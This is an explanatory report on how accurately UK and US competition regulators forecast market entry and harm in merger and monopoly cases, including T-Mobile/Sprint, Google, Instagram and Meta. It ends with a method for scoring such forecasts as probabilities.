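How strong the evidence must be also depends on the stage of the review. In Phase I, a short first review, the CMA acts if it sees a realistic prospect of harm, so it needs compelling evidence to clear a merger because of expected entry. In Phase II, the in-depth investigation, it acts only if harm is more likely than not, so weaker evidence of entry can be enough. Until 2014, the Office of Fair Trading (OFT) handled Phase I and the Competition Commission (CC) handled Phase II.

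### Eight mergers, checked afterwards

The CMA hired the accounting firm KPMG to find out whether predicted competitors had appeared. KPMG's *Entry and expansion in UK merger cases* (2017) covers eight mergers that the CMA or its predecessors cleared between 2009 and 2015, at least partly because the regulators expected new competitors to enter or existing ones to expand. KPMG read the case files, interviewed companies and compared prices where it could.

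| Merger | Review | Prediction | What happened | As predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield City Taxis and Mercury Taxis | Phase I, 2015 | Uber and Gett would expand | Uber grew fast, but Gett was not operating in Sheffield | Yes |
| Web Reservations International and Hostelbookers (hostel booking) | Phase I, 2013 | Booking.com and Expedia would expand | Both did | Yes |
| CooperVision and Sauflon (contact lenses) | Phase I, 2014 | Johnson & Johnson would enter one segment and Bausch & Lomb would expand in it | Both sold lenses in the segment | Yes, on limited evidence |
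| Cartonplast and Demes (plastic pads for the glass industry) | Phase I, 2010 | PLS, which supplied the can industry, would enter | PLS stayed out, but an existing rival, Loadhog, expanded | Not by the named firm |
| Ballyclare and LHD (firefighters' protective clothing) | Phase I, 2014 | Hunter Apparel would expand | Hunter bid for contracts but won none | Unclear |
| Cineworld and City Screen (cinemas) | Phase II, 2013 | New cinemas would open in several places | One never opened in Brighton, and Southampton's opened about nine months late | No |
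| Zipcar and Streetcar (London car clubs) | Phase II, 2010 | Several firms would enter or expand | Most stayed out or soon left | No |
| NBTY and Julian Graves (nuts, seeds and dried fruit) | Phase II, 2009 | Small specialist shops could enter easily | Two opened across the 17 areas of concern | No |

Three predictions came true, all from Phase I. In all three Phase II cases, entry did not happen as the CC had predicted. The difference is consistent with the two legal tests, but with so few cases it may also be partly due to chance.

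Prices seem to have risen after the Phase II mergers. Cinema ticket prices in Brighton rose 32% after inflation, 19 percentage points more than in towns with similar populations and 6 points more than in towns in the same region. Zipcar's cheapest weekday rate rose from £37 to £54 a day after inflation, while its main rival's rates fell. At Holland & Barrett, the health food chain that NBTY owned, prices rose more than Tesco's for 17 of 21 products. KPMG did not conclude that the mergers caused these increases, because it had not controlled for costs and other influences.

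There is also some reason to be cautious about the predictions that came true. KPMG's information on the contact lens market came largely from CooperVision, the merged company, which had a reason to describe its market as competitive. KPMG checked the Sheffield prediction little more than a year after the merger. During that year, the city council proposed new taxi rules that Uber said would probably have made it leave. The council withdrew the rules after the CMA objected in writing, so the prediction came true partly because the regulator that made it intervened.

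KPMG's sample cannot show how often entry forecasts are right in general. KPMG and the CMA picked the eight cases from a list of 15 because they expected them to be informative, with clear predictions to test, not because the cases were representative. All eight were clearances, so they cannot reveal entry that the regulators failed to foresee.

### Which entrants regulators foresaw

KPMG judged that the authorities had generally been good at predicting entry by firms from closely related markets. Booking.com and Expedia already sold hotel rooms when the OFT predicted that they would sell more hostel beds, and Johnson & Johnson already sold other kinds of contact lens. PLS and Hunter also came from related markets, but PLS, which already rented pads to the can industry, did not enter. Hunter had won a contract with Dublin's fire brigade, but told KPMG that this did not help it in Britain,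 where contract terms were different and fire services rarely changed supplier. Being in a related market helps, but a reader should still ask how the firm would win its first customers.

The CC made several predictions about cinemas at the same time, and how far each project had progressed turned out to be a good guide to whether it would open. Planning permission was stronger evidence than negotiations or a developer's confidence. Curzon already had permission for a cinema that could draw customers from Clapham, and it opened about three months late. The developer in Southampton had permission in principle but still needed detailed approval. The developer in Brighton had no permission, though it put the chance of building the cinema at 65%. Rival cinema chains doubted it, and the council would not commit. In Edinburgh, the CC had noted that Curzon was in advanced negotiations over a cinema,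 but Curzon did not open one.

The CC was more cautious about Aberdeen, Bury St Edmunds and Cambridge, where it expected no timely new cinema and made the merging companies sell an existing one in each place. Apart from those sales, no competitor entered any of the three. These predictions were easier to get right, because in most places no new cinema opens within a few years.

Products that worked differently from those already on the market were harder to predict, though the CMA correctly predicted that Uber's app would compete strongly in Sheffield. The OFT knew that Loadhog's pads had a different design, but it concentrated on PLS and looked less closely at how much Loadhog might grow. In London, the only large new car club was DriveNow, a joint venture between BMW and the rental company Sixt. Its customers could pick up a car in one place and leave it in another, while Zipcar's had to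 return theirs to where they had picked them up. The CC had named Sixt as a possible entrant but had not predicted this kind of service.

The London case also shows that a regulator can give too much weight to a forecast of demand. Several firms, including Hertz, had warned the CC that barriers to entry were high. The CC accepted that new car clubs would struggle to get on-street parking, which each borough controls separately, but thought that a fast-growing market would make up for this. Carplus, a non-profit that promotes shared transport, had expected membership to grow eightfold by 2020, but London's clubs grew only from about 130,000 members in 2010 to 140,000 in 2013. Greenwheels, one of the predicted entrants, arrived in December 2011 and left in March 2013.

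DriveNow arrived four years after the merger, well outside the usual two-year window. By 2017 the merged firm's share of London's car club fleet had fallen by nearly 19 percentage points, more than it had gained by buying Streetcar. KPMG's fleet data were incomplete, but they suggest that competition did eventually grow. A forecast that a market will open up can be wrong over two years and roughly right over seven, so a forecast that gives no date is hard to judge.

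The CC also misjudged who would expand in the market for nuts and dried fruit. It thought small specialist shops could enter easily and supermarkets were unlikely to extend their ranges. Few shops opened, while Tesco told KPMG that it and other supermarkets had greatly expanded their ranges. In each Phase II case, the regulator knew roughly where new competition could come from but failed to predict which firms would provide it or when. KPMG recommended that the CMA look more closely at the cost of entry, the ability of small firms to grow, and local rules. In *Evaluations suggest ways to further improve merger review*, the CMA said it was planning changes.

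### The attempt to make Dish a fourth carrier

In the United States, the Justice Department went further and tried to create a competitor. In April 2018 T-Mobile, the third-largest mobile carrier, announced that it would buy Sprint, the fourth-largest, for $26.5 billion, which would leave three national networks. One estimate put the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, at about 2,631 before the merger and 3,045 after it, which exceeded the thresholds then in force. According to Hazlett and Crandall's *No 'Cozy Triopoly'* (2024), regulators had stopped mergers in 2011 and 2014 that would have cut the number of carriers from four to three.

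In July 2019 the department agreed to the deal on condition that T-Mobile help Dish replace Sprint. Dish already owned a large amount of spectrum, the licences to use particular radio frequencies. Under the settlement it would buy Boost Mobile, Sprint's prepaid phone business, along with more spectrum and cell sites (letter from Senator Warren's office, 2025). It would also have access to T-Mobile's network while it built its own. Sprint had earned 12.9% of the industry's revenue in 2019, a measure of the competition that Dish had to replace. Ten states sued to block the merger and lost, and it closed on 1 April 2020.

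Dish took over Boost's 9.3 million customers and began to build a 5G network, but then lost customers and ran short of money. At the end of 2023 it combined with EchoStar, a satellite company with $1.9 billion in cash, according to PhoneArena's *FCC officially lets EchoStar off the hook*. In 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates spectrum, threatened to investigate whether EchoStar was building its network on schedule and using all its licences. EchoStar agreed in August to sell spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion and in September to sell more to SpaceX for $17 billion, which ended its attempt to run a national network.

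The AT&T sale took longer to close than EchoStar had expected. On 30 June 2026, EchoStar's wireless units and its pay-television unit, Dish DBS, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection. Dish DBS could not repay $2 billion of debt due the next day, and the wireless filing was meant to help wind down the 5G network, according to Reuters' *EchoStar’s Dish DBS, wireless units file for prepackaged bankruptcy* (2026). PhoneArena reported that Judge Timothy Kelly granted the Justice Department's request that year to end EchoStar's commitment to build and operate a mobile network.

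Dish DBS has since left bankruptcy with $4.35 billion less debt, according to SatNews' *EchoStar’s DISH DBS Exits Chapter 11 Reorganization Following $4.35 Billion Debt Reduction* (2026). The wireless business has not settled with all its creditors. In November it agreed to pay the mast owner American Tower $525 million, while another mast owner, Crown Castle, was still pursuing $3.5 billion in unpaid leases (Neenan, *Dish to Settle With American Tower for $525 Million*, 2026). Boost still sells phone service, but it now relies mainly on AT&T's towers, and on T-Mobile's where AT&T has no coverage.

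### Whether the plan or the pressure failed

Critics say the plan was bad from the start. In a 2021 article that Hazlett and Crandall quote, the economist Fiona Scott Morton and Melody Wang wrote that it was already falling apart. Bloomberg Law's *EchoStar Airwaves Sale Spells Death for 4-Player Mobile Market* (2025) reported that some antitrust experts saw the spectrum sales as a regulatory failure dating from Donald Trump's first term, when the government approved the plan. Dish had to build a national network, keep Boost's customers and raise money while its television business was shrinking and it depended on the network of a company it was supposed to challenge.

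The alternative view is that Dish was making progress until the government forced it to give up its spectrum. Forrester (2026), in *EchoStar confirms Dish DBS bankruptcy*, wrote that the spectrum sales were meant to ease FCC pressure over missed construction commitments. PhoneArena mentioned speculation, without giving evidence, that FCC chairman Brendan Carr wanted some of the spectrum to go to SpaceX. Dish might have completed its network if the FCC had given it more time.

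The dates support the critics. Dish's share price fell by 82% between April 2018 and May 2023, two years before the FCC's threat. Hazlett and Crandall wrote in the summer of 2024, a year before the spectrum sales, that Dish was losing market share rapidly and could not plausibly restrain its rivals' prices. They were defending the merger, so they had no obvious reason to agree with its critics about the remedy. By then, more than four years after T-Mobile bought Sprint, Dish had already failed the test's requirements that entry be timely and sufficient.

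The pressure still mattered because it removed the chance of a later recovery and probably determined when Dish sold its spectrum. But AT&T and SpaceX offered about $40 billion for the licences, so Dish had a strong financial reason to sell even without a threat. A regulator that relies on a company to enter a market should ask whether the company could earn more by selling its assets to the firms already there.

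A forecast that new competitors will appear also has to account for the government's own later decisions. The Justice Department's plan depended on the FCC staying patient for years and through changes of administration, just as the predictions about Sheffield and Brighton depended on local councils.

### What happened to wireless prices

Dish clearly did not replace Sprint, but economists and politicians still disagree about whether the merger raised prices.

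Hazlett and Crandall found that an official index of wireless carriers' prices, adjusted for general changes in producer prices, fell by 9.8% in the three years before T-Mobile's merger with Sprint and by 15.3% in the three years after. They concluded that the merger had benefited consumers, because Sprint's spectrum allowed T-Mobile to build a better network. T-Mobile's shares also beat the stock market by about 42% between April 2018 and May 2023, while Verizon's and AT&T's trailed it by about 40% and 44%. If the three companies had quietly kept prices high together, Verizon's and AT&T's shares should have done well too.

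The price comparison is weaker than it looks. A phone bill that stayed the same while other prices rose 18% would have fallen 15.3% after adjusting for inflation, and inflation was unusually high in 2021 and 2022. The comparison also has no control group, so it cannot show what prices would have been if Sprint had survived.

The evidence on the other side has similar problems. The office of Senator Warren, who had opposed the merger from the beginning, pointed to higher prices on several carriers' plans since the merger, but the carriers might have raised those prices anyway. It also cited research finding that customers in countries with three networks pay two to three times as much as those in countries with four. But countries differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a single merger.

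If Hazlett and Crandall are right, the Justice Department was wrong to think that the market needed a fourth carrier and wrong to think that Dish would become one, and the two mistakes partly cancelled out. If Warren is right, the second mistake harmed customers.

### Which remedies work

The Dish settlement fits a pattern that regulators have found in their own remedies. In *Merger remedy evaluations* (2019), the CMA reviewed 18 cases using case files and interviews with people involved. It concluded that structural remedies, which change who owns a business, usually work better than behavioural remedies, which are promises about how a company will act. Promises are harder to design and monitor, and they tend to fit the market less well as it changes. They can work for a limited time in a mature industry that already has a strong regulator, if there is clear evidence that the need for them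 will end.

The CMA's 18 cases do not give a success rate, because it deliberately included more unusual and difficult remedies than it normally uses. Kwoka's much smaller set of remedy cases, which Vita criticised, cannot give a reliable one either. CMA staff still drew useful practical lessons, finding that a sale could go wrong if the regulator was vague about what the package included, let the business deteriorate before the sale, or did not check the buyer thoroughly. Separately, the CMA reviewed 99 older remedies for measures that were no longer needed or might now be restricting competition, and removed 72.

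The FTC's 2017 study of its merger remedies from 2006 to 2012 found that competition recovered every time the FTC required merging companies to sell a complete, working business. It recovered about 70% of the time when they sold only selected assets.

Dish received a phone brand with millions of customers but no working network. It had to assemble one from licences and cell sites, and meanwhile relied on T-Mobile's promise of network access. The remedy combined a partial sale with a behavioural promise, in a market where the technology was changing and the new owner had never run a mobile network.

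## Checking predictions about fast-changing technology markets

Dish had to replace a company in a market whose product stayed much the same, but in newer technology markets, officials also have to predict which products people will use. An unusually full record of such predictions became public in 2021, when Politico published 312 pages of internal FTC memos about Google, most of which the agency had never released.

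### What FTC staff expected of Google in 2012

The FTC began investigating Google in June 2011. By August 2012 its staff lawyers were recommending that the commissioners sue over several practices, including deals that kept other websites from using rival search engines, while its economists were recommending that they close the case. In 2013 all five commissioners voted not to sue.

The two groups disagreed sharply about phones. The economists put mobile at 8% of searches and an even smaller share of search advertising revenue, and gave it little weight, though they noted that this was changing fast. They also expected rivals to challenge Google in phone operating systems. Google's Android and Apple's iOS together had 77% of the US smartphone market at the end of 2011, up from 30% two years earlier, and the economists reasoned that the shares could move again.

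The lawyers used Google's own figures, which showed mobile rising from 9.5% to 17.3% of searches in 2011. They had also read internal documents in which both Google and Microsoft expected mobile to overtake desktop soon. Contracts with Apple and the four main US carriers made Google the default search engine on 86% of devices, and the lawyers wanted to end the exclusive terms in those contracts.

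| Staff | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | People would keep searching mainly on computers | Phones and tablets produced about 62% of searches by 2021 |
| Economists | Companies such as Microsoft, Mozilla or Amazon would compete with Google in phone software | Nearly all US smartphones run Android or iOS |
| Economists | Yahoo and Microsoft's Bing, with a steady 30% of searches, would keep competing strongly | Later estimates gave Google 86% to 90% of US searches |
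| Lawyers | Mobile would soon overtake desktop | It did |
| Lawyers | Online advertising had little room to grow outside search and social media | YouTube sold $28.8 billion of advertising in 2021 |

Part of the disagreement about mobile was over a fact the agency could have checked, as the lawyers' figure was twice the economists'. Neither of the two directors who reviewed the memos seems to have tried to find out which was right. But the growth rate mattered more than the starting point. On the lawyers' figures, the ratio of mobile to desktop searches rose from 0.10 to 0.21. If it had kept doubling every year, mobile would have overtaken desktop in a little over two years. Starting from the economists' 8% would have added about one more year. Growth usually slows, but even at 50% a year mobile would have caught up in about four years.

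The economists made a different mistake about phone software. They expected market shares to keep changing because they had changed quickly before, but the market was settling on two systems. Developers write apps for the phones that most people own, and people buy the phones that have the most apps. Because of this network effect, a rapid change in market shares can be the last one for a long time.

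### Whether the mistakes mattered

The privacy group EPIC argues in *Records Show FTC Botched Google Antitrust Investigation* (2021) that the commissioners rejected their lawyers' advice on mobile deals because mobile was a small part of search, a view that "quickly proved outdated".

In *The 2012 FTC staff papers*, Google answered its critics by saying that every part of the agency that reviewed the case had supported the decision not to sue over the design of its search engine. This is true, but it covers only part of the case. The FTC's lawyers thought it a close question whether Google broke the law by favouring its own services in search results, and did not recommend suing over that. They did recommend suing over Google's exclusive deals with websites, its use of content from rivals such as Yelp, and its limits on how advertisers could use their own data.

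Manne and Auer (2021) gave the fullest defence of the FTC in *The FTC Did Not ‘Fumble the Future’ in Its Google Search Investigation*. They argued that in fast-moving markets "false predictions are the norm", and that officials should choose policies that do little damage if the predictions are wrong. They pointed out that the economists' advice had rested mainly on doubts that Google had harmed anyone or that any remedy would work. Ken Heyer, a director in the economics bureau, had quoted Yogi Berra on the difficulty of predicting the future and called his own conclusions tentative. A better forecast about phones might not have changed his recommendation.

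Manne and Auer suggest asking whether virtually everyone made the same mistakes, since that would show that the market was hard to predict. By this test, the staff's failure to foresee the growth of online advertising is easier to excuse, because the lawyers, who otherwise had the better record, made that mistake in their memo. The economists' failure to foresee the shift to mobile is harder to excuse, because the lawyers, Google and Microsoft had all seen it coming and the economists had access to the same documents.

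The lawyers made mistakes that favoured suing, too. They claimed that 92% of Yelp's users came from Google. Manne and Auer show that this figure counted only browser visits to Yelp's website. They also show that Yelp's chief executive said in 2012 that 40% of its searches came from its mobile apps. The correction weakens the lawyers' claim that Yelp depended on Google, and the 40% share undermines the economists' view that mobile was unimportant.

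Manne and Auer also argue that the lawyers were wrong to treat the cost of developing search algorithms as a barrier to entry, because Bing and DuckDuckGo both entered. But if entry has to be large enough to replace lost competition, as in the CMA's test, neither company's entry shows that the lawyers were wrong.

The economists clearly misjudged mobile, but it is less clear that their error produced a miss, which requires harm. Manne and Auer think Google's lead is as consistent with a better product as with unfair conduct, and they note that European remedies against Google did not produce the results officials expected. The evidence for harm has grown since they wrote, because the Justice Department has won a search monopoly case against Google. Both sides have appealed, and the 2025 remedy may change (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

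### Defaults and switching

The economists also thought it mattered little which search engine came with a phone. A user could change the setting or download another app with "a few taps", so they called the effort of switching trivial. Heyer agreed with most of their memo, but suggested finding out how much Google paid to be the default, because Google would not pay large sums for a position of little value. The published memos do not show that anyone followed this up.

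Google paid Apple $1 billion in 2014 to be its default search engine, and in 2021 it spent $26.3 billion on default status on phones and browsers. These payments are strong evidence that many people never change the default, but they do not prove that the deals harmed consumers. Manne and Auer argue that bidding for the position is a form of competition, and that some of the money reaches consumers as cheaper phones. Apple also told European officials that in many countries it chose Google because it was the best product. Those arguments are about harm, but the economists' claim was about how users behave, and it could have been tested in 2012 with Heyer's question.

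They also made the market look more open by counting users. In a given month, about as many people used Yahoo or Bing as used Google, and around 80% of people used some search engine other than Google. But this method counts someone who used Bing once and Google a thousand times equally as a customer of both. When the same data firm counted searches, Google had about 67%, and Yahoo and Bing together had 29%.

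### Instagram and Waze

Six days after the FTC's economists finished their memo, Britain's OFT cleared Facebook's purchase of the photo-sharing app Instagram. In November 2013 it cleared Google's purchase of Waze, a navigation app that builds its maps from information drivers supply. *Ex-post Assessment of Merger Control Decisions in Digital Markets* (Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues, 2019), a review the CMA commissioned from the consultancy Lear, examined what happened after both mergers.

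The Competition and Markets Authority's *Assessment of merger control decisions in digital markets* (2019) tried to avoid judging officials with hindsight by asking separately what happened to the market afterwards and whether each assessment "was reasonable based on the evidence available at the time". A decision can pass one test and fail the other. The review covered four clearance decisions, so, like KPMG's study of entry, it could find misses but not false alarms.

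The OFT had considered three ways in which Facebook's deal might do harm.

- The two companies competed in photo apps, but the OFT thought that other apps were stronger rivals to Instagram and that photo apps held little appeal for advertisers.
- Instagram might grow into a social network that competed with Facebook for advertising. The OFT found no evidence that it was particularly well placed to do so in the short run.
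- Facebook might stop people from posting Instagram photos on other networks. The OFT expected this to drive users away from Instagram and so to be unprofitable.

Instagram did become a social network that sold advertising, but under Facebook's ownership. Its UK users grew from 14 million in March 2015 to 26 million in September 2018. Over roughly the same period, Facebook's share of the time people in Britain spent on social networks fell from 86% to 58%, while Instagram's rose from 4% to 11%. Snapchat, the only other network to gain much share, had 18% by 2018. The combined share of Facebook and Instagram therefore fell from 90% to 69%, yet the company's advertising revenue rose and its lead over other networks widened.

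Argentesi and colleagues concluded that the OFT might have underestimated Instagram, given the evidence it already had. Data from the time of the merger showed that Instagram's users were unusually engaged compared with those of other photo apps and social networks. Argentesi and colleagues put more weight on the OFT's failure to examine what advertisers look for when buying space. Advertisers pay more for people they cannot reach elsewhere, a large audience and detailed information about users, and owning Instagram probably strengthened Facebook in all three respects.

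Even so, they did not conclude that the clearance had harmed anyone. If Instagram would have become popular without Facebook, the merger removed a strong competitor. If it would have struggled, the merger may have helped Facebook compete with Twitter and Snapchat. Either way, Facebook gave Instagram better infrastructure and its knowledge of advertising, which benefited users and advertisers. Nobody can observe how Instagram would have done on its own, and its success under Facebook is weak evidence of this because Facebook contributed to that success.

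The OFT cleared the Waze deal for similar reasons. It judged that Waze had too few UK users to build maps as good as Google's, that its growth was uncertain, and that other apps, above all Apple Maps, would still compete with Google. Argentesi and colleagues thought that the OFT had relied too heavily on Apple Maps, which ran only on Apple's devices, then about 30% of UK smartphone sales. If Google had added advertisements to its Android app, Android users could not have switched to Apple Maps. They also found signs that Waze had identified a promising way to grow. The OFT looked only at the users of the two apps, both of which were free, and did not consider how location data might strengthen Google in advertising.

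Waze gained users after the merger, and Google Maps remained the main service. Argentesi and colleagues could not determine whether an independent Waze would have grown, found another buyer or failed. Both deals are therefore best treated as possible misses. The evidence that the OFT left out important questions is much stronger than the evidence that consumers ended up worse off.

### The case against Meta

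The FTC also let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. In December 2020 it sued to undo both deals. It alleged that Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, had held a monopoly since 2011 in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends. It said Facebook and Instagram competed in that market only with Snapchat and a small network called MeWe. The FTC was now treating its own clearances as mistaken forecasts and predicting that the monopoly would last unless a court stepped in.

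The judge, James Boasberg, dismissed the first complaint in 2021 because it contained too little about Meta's monopoly power, and let a revised one proceed in 2022. After a trial of more than six weeks in the spring of 2025, he ruled for Meta that November. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), he noted that his 2021 and 2022 rulings had not mentioned TikTok, which he now called Meta's "fiercest rival".

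TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 with a feed of short videos that an algorithm chose according to each user's interests, regardless of who made them. By early 2025, more than 170 million Americans a month were using it. Meta copied the format with Reels, and posts from friends now account for only 17% of the time Americans spend on Facebook and 7% of the time they spend on Instagram.

Boasberg attributed this partly to smartphones. In 2011, 35% of Americans owned one, compared with 91% in 2024, and faster and cheaper mobile data let people watch video anywhere. People also began sharing news with friends in group chats instead of public posts. The growth of mobile, which the FTC's economists had underestimated in 2012, helped make the market that the agency's lawyers defined in 2020 less distinct.

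The FTC argued that TikTok and YouTube were a different kind of product from Meta's apps, but users had already switched between them during outages. When TikTok briefly went offline in the United States in 2025, the largest share of the time its users freed up went to Facebook, followed by Instagram and YouTube (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Key Excerpts*). When Meta's apps were unavailable, people turned first to TikTok and YouTube. The agency underestimated this switching, whereas its economists had overestimated how readily people would switch search engines.

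Meta's share of the market depended heavily on which apps Boasberg included and on how he measured use.

| Apps in the market | Measure | Meta's share |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's apps, Snapchat, MeWe, TikTok and YouTube | Time spent | about 30% |
| The same without YouTube | Time spent, FTC expert's figures | 54% |
| The same without YouTube | Monthly users, FTC expert's figures | 59% |
| The same without YouTube | Daily users, FTC expert's figures | 62% |
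| The same without YouTube | Time spent, outside data that Meta uses | 42% |

He thought time spent was the best single measure, because most people have all the main apps and counting users would pull every share towards "an uninformative tie". The FTC's economists had run into the same problem when they counted Bing's users. Time spent has its own bias, since watching a video takes longer than looking at a photo, so he checked it against the user counts. He cited an appeals court's statement that the Supreme Court has never found a monopoly with a share below 75%, and none of the figures came close to that.

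Boasberg also described a weakness in any such calculation, which is that the law makes a court put each product either in the market or out of it, although competition is a matter of degree. Even if YouTube belonged outside the market, it would still draw some users away from Meta, so a market share for Meta calculated without it would be too high.

The loss does not prove that the FTC raised a false alarm, because Boasberg did not decide whether Meta had a monopoly in 2012 or 2020. He allowed that a separate market for social networking might once have made sense. Buying Instagram may have harmed competition for several years before TikTok arrived, but the prediction that Meta's dominance would last failed. The FTC may therefore have missed a harm in 2012 and then overestimated how long it would continue.

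### The date at which a court judges a monopoly

Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a court for an injunction when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In his ruling, Boasberg read the present tense literally. An injunction stops current or imminent violations, so the FTC had to show that Meta was a monopolist at the time of judgment, nearly five years after the agency sued.

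The FTC announced its appeal in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026) quotes an FTC spokesman as saying that Meta's market power was "on full display for everyone to see in 2020". Koenig's *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing* (2026) reports that the agency's opening brief in May argued that the court should have judged the question as of the date of the complaint. The brief also said that no other court had made the agency prove a violation as of the date of the decision, according to MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026). Boasberg had cited a 2023 ruling from his own district court that he said reached the same result as his.

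The District of Columbia and 28 states support the FTC, arguing that judging liability as of the date a case is filed deters companies from breaking the law, according to MLex's *US states file amicus brief in support of FTC* (2026). Under Boasberg's rule, a company that used an unlawful monopoly for years could escape an injunction if a new rival appeared before the verdict, so it would have a reason to prolong the case. The FTC's rule, however, could let a court break up a company to end a monopoly that no longer existed.

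An earlier date alone might not be enough for the FTC to win. With TikTok in the market and YouTube out, Meta's expert put Meta's share of time at 58% in 2022, compared with the FTC expert's 54% in 2025. The 2022 share is still well below the usual level for a monopoly. An earlier date would help the FTC mainly if the court also defined the market as it stood in 2020 and left TikTok out. That is possible, because people used the apps differently then, but the FTC would have to prove it.

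Meta stressed in its August answer how little of what its users see now comes from friends, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, filed a brief supporting Meta. The court had not yet scheduled oral argument. In early October, the FTC was still pressing to revive the case, MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported.

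If Boasberg's reading stands, whenever the FTC sues under this section it will have to predict that the monopoly will still exist when the judge decides. By then, a forecast of market structure that was sound when the agency filed it may be out of date.

### Young companies and short horizons

Regulators often face questions like those the OFT faced about Instagram and Waze. Google, Facebook and Amazon bought 299 companies between 2008 and 2018, according to Argentesi and colleagues. Nearly 60% of them were no more than four years old, and the median company that Facebook bought was two and a half years old. A company that young may have almost no market share whether it is the most promising challenger or about to fail, so its current share is of little use in predicting which.

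Market shares can mislead even in an established market if officials measure the wrong thing. When the OFT cleared the travel company Priceline's purchase of Kayak in 2013, it relied mainly on Kayak's small market share. But Kayak only compared prices and sent people elsewhere to book, while Priceline's sites took bookings and charged hotels much larger commissions. Kayak's share of revenue may therefore have understated how much it mattered to travellers.

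The usual two-year horizon can also hide an error. Instagram began selling advertising in Britain in 2015, three years after its merger with Facebook. A forecast that it would not compete for UK advertising within two years would have been literally correct, though Facebook's ownership may have affected the timing. Argentesi and colleagues recommended looking further ahead in digital markets. They acknowledged that this would make forecasts less certain and could leave a regulator unable to meet the standard of proof for blocking a merger, but they still favoured taking more risk, partly because they thought wrongly cleared mergers could be especially harmful in these markets.

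Argentesi and colleagues also suggested that regulators consider the purchase price. A very high price may show that the buyer expects to gain more than the target's current business is worth, perhaps because it is removing a threat. This evidence is not conclusive, since the buyer may instead expect to run the business better. The researchers also suggested that regulators sometimes use dawn raids, which are unannounced searches, to find the target's plans and learn whether the buyer saw the target as a threat.

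The Google case supports looking at companies' internal documents. The best forecast of mobile search available to the FTC in 2012 came from the internal papers of Google and Microsoft, which had money at stake and no reason to mislead themselves. What a company tells a regulator during a case deserves less trust. Even sincere plans can fail, as they did for the developer who gave the Brighton cinema a 65% chance of opening.

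## Turning a track record into a level of confidence

The developer of the Brighton cinema, which never opened, had given a probability that it would. Regulators rarely give probabilities. They write that entry is likely, or that a merger may restrict competition, without saying how sure they are or how often such forecasts come true.

The legal tests give a rough guide to how likely British regulators think a predicted harm is. The CMA can open an in-depth investigation if it sees a "realistic prospect" of harm, which can be any chance that is more than fanciful, even one below 50%, according to Frontier Economics' *The CMA's Revised Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2021), a submission from a consultancy that advises companies on CMA reviews. A "realistic prospect" may therefore mean a 20% chance of harm, and even a final decision against a merger may mean only a 51% chance.

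### From a claim to a probability

A reader can turn a regulator's claim into a probability in five steps.

1. Restate the claim with something to measure, a threshold and a date.
2. Choose a reference class, the group of past cases that will serve as a guide to the new one.
3. Find the base rate, which is how often the predicted outcome occurred in that class.
4. Adjust for the ways in which the new case differs.
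5. State a probability, and say what evidence would change it.

Suppose a regulator clears a merger between two bicycle-hire firms in a city because it expects a scooter company to start hiring out bicycles there. Nobody can score the claim that "new competition will emerge" as right or wrong, because it gives no market share or date. A reader could restate it as "by the end of 2028, the scooter company will supply at least 10% of the city's bicycle hires", choosing 10% because that was the smaller firm's share before the merger. If the regulator objects to this version, it can say what share or date it had in mind.

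The closest reference class is probably the eight British clearances that KPMG checked. Three to five of those predictions came true, depending on how one counts the doubtful cases, so the base rate is about 50%. A narrower class would resemble the new case more closely but give a less reliable rate. For instance, all three of KPMG's Phase II predictions failed, but three cases are too few to show that such predictions always fail. When two reasonable classes give different rates, the gap between them roughly indicates how uncertain the starting estimate is.

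Breaking the forecast into parts can help a forecaster adjust the base rate. Frontier Economics cites research which found that people judge uncertain outcomes better when they consider each possibility separately instead of making one overall guess. Suppose the scooter company has a 50% chance of getting a council permit, an 80% chance of launching if it gets one, and an 80% chance of reaching a 10% share if it launches. Multiplying these gives 32%, well below the base rate. But these probabilities are guesses, and the base rate already reflects some of the permit risk because some of KPMG's cases also involved local permits. A forecaster might reasonably settle on 40%.

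The forecaster should then say what would change that figure. If the council grants the permit, the chance might rise to 70%. If it refuses, the chance might fall to 10%, since an appeal could still succeed. Because the council is equally likely to grant or refuse the permit, the two figures have to average 40%, as they do here. If they didn't, at least one of the forecaster's numbers would be wrong.

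Multiplying the probabilities of the parts gives the chance that competition will arrive in one particular way. The chance that some firm will replace the lost competition is higher than the chance that a particular firm will. In KPMG's case about plastic pads for the glass industry, the firm the OFT had named did not enter the market, but an existing rival grew.

A prediction of harm also combines several judgements. A merger can reduce future competition only if the two firms would otherwise have competed. In an example from Frontier Economics, there is a 70% chance that they would have competed and, if so, an 80% chance that the merger would do harm, which makes harm 56% likely. The consultancy adds that a 10% chance of large enough cost savings would cut this to 49% and so reverse the decision. It gets 49% by subtracting the full 10 points from the 80%, which assumes that the savings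 arise only in cases where the merger would otherwise do harm. If savings are equally likely in every case, the answer is 0.56 × 0.9, or 50.4%, and the decision stands. The consultancy's clients would benefit from a higher bar for blocking mergers, but it is right that several fairly confident judgements can combine to give a probability close to 50%.

### Scoring the eight entry predictions

The Brier score measures how close stated probabilities were to what happened. Each prediction counts as 1 if it came true and 0 if it did not, and the score is the average squared difference between those values and the stated probabilities. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

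The British authorities gave no probabilities, so the reader has to assume some. If "likely" meant 80%, each correct prediction adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the total, and each wrong one adds 0.8², or 0.64. With four of the eight correct, the score is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.04 + 4 \times 0.64}{8} = 0.34$$

| Predictions counted as correct | Score at 80% for all eight | Score at 80% for Phase I and 55% for Phase II |
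|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.415 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.265 | 0.14 |

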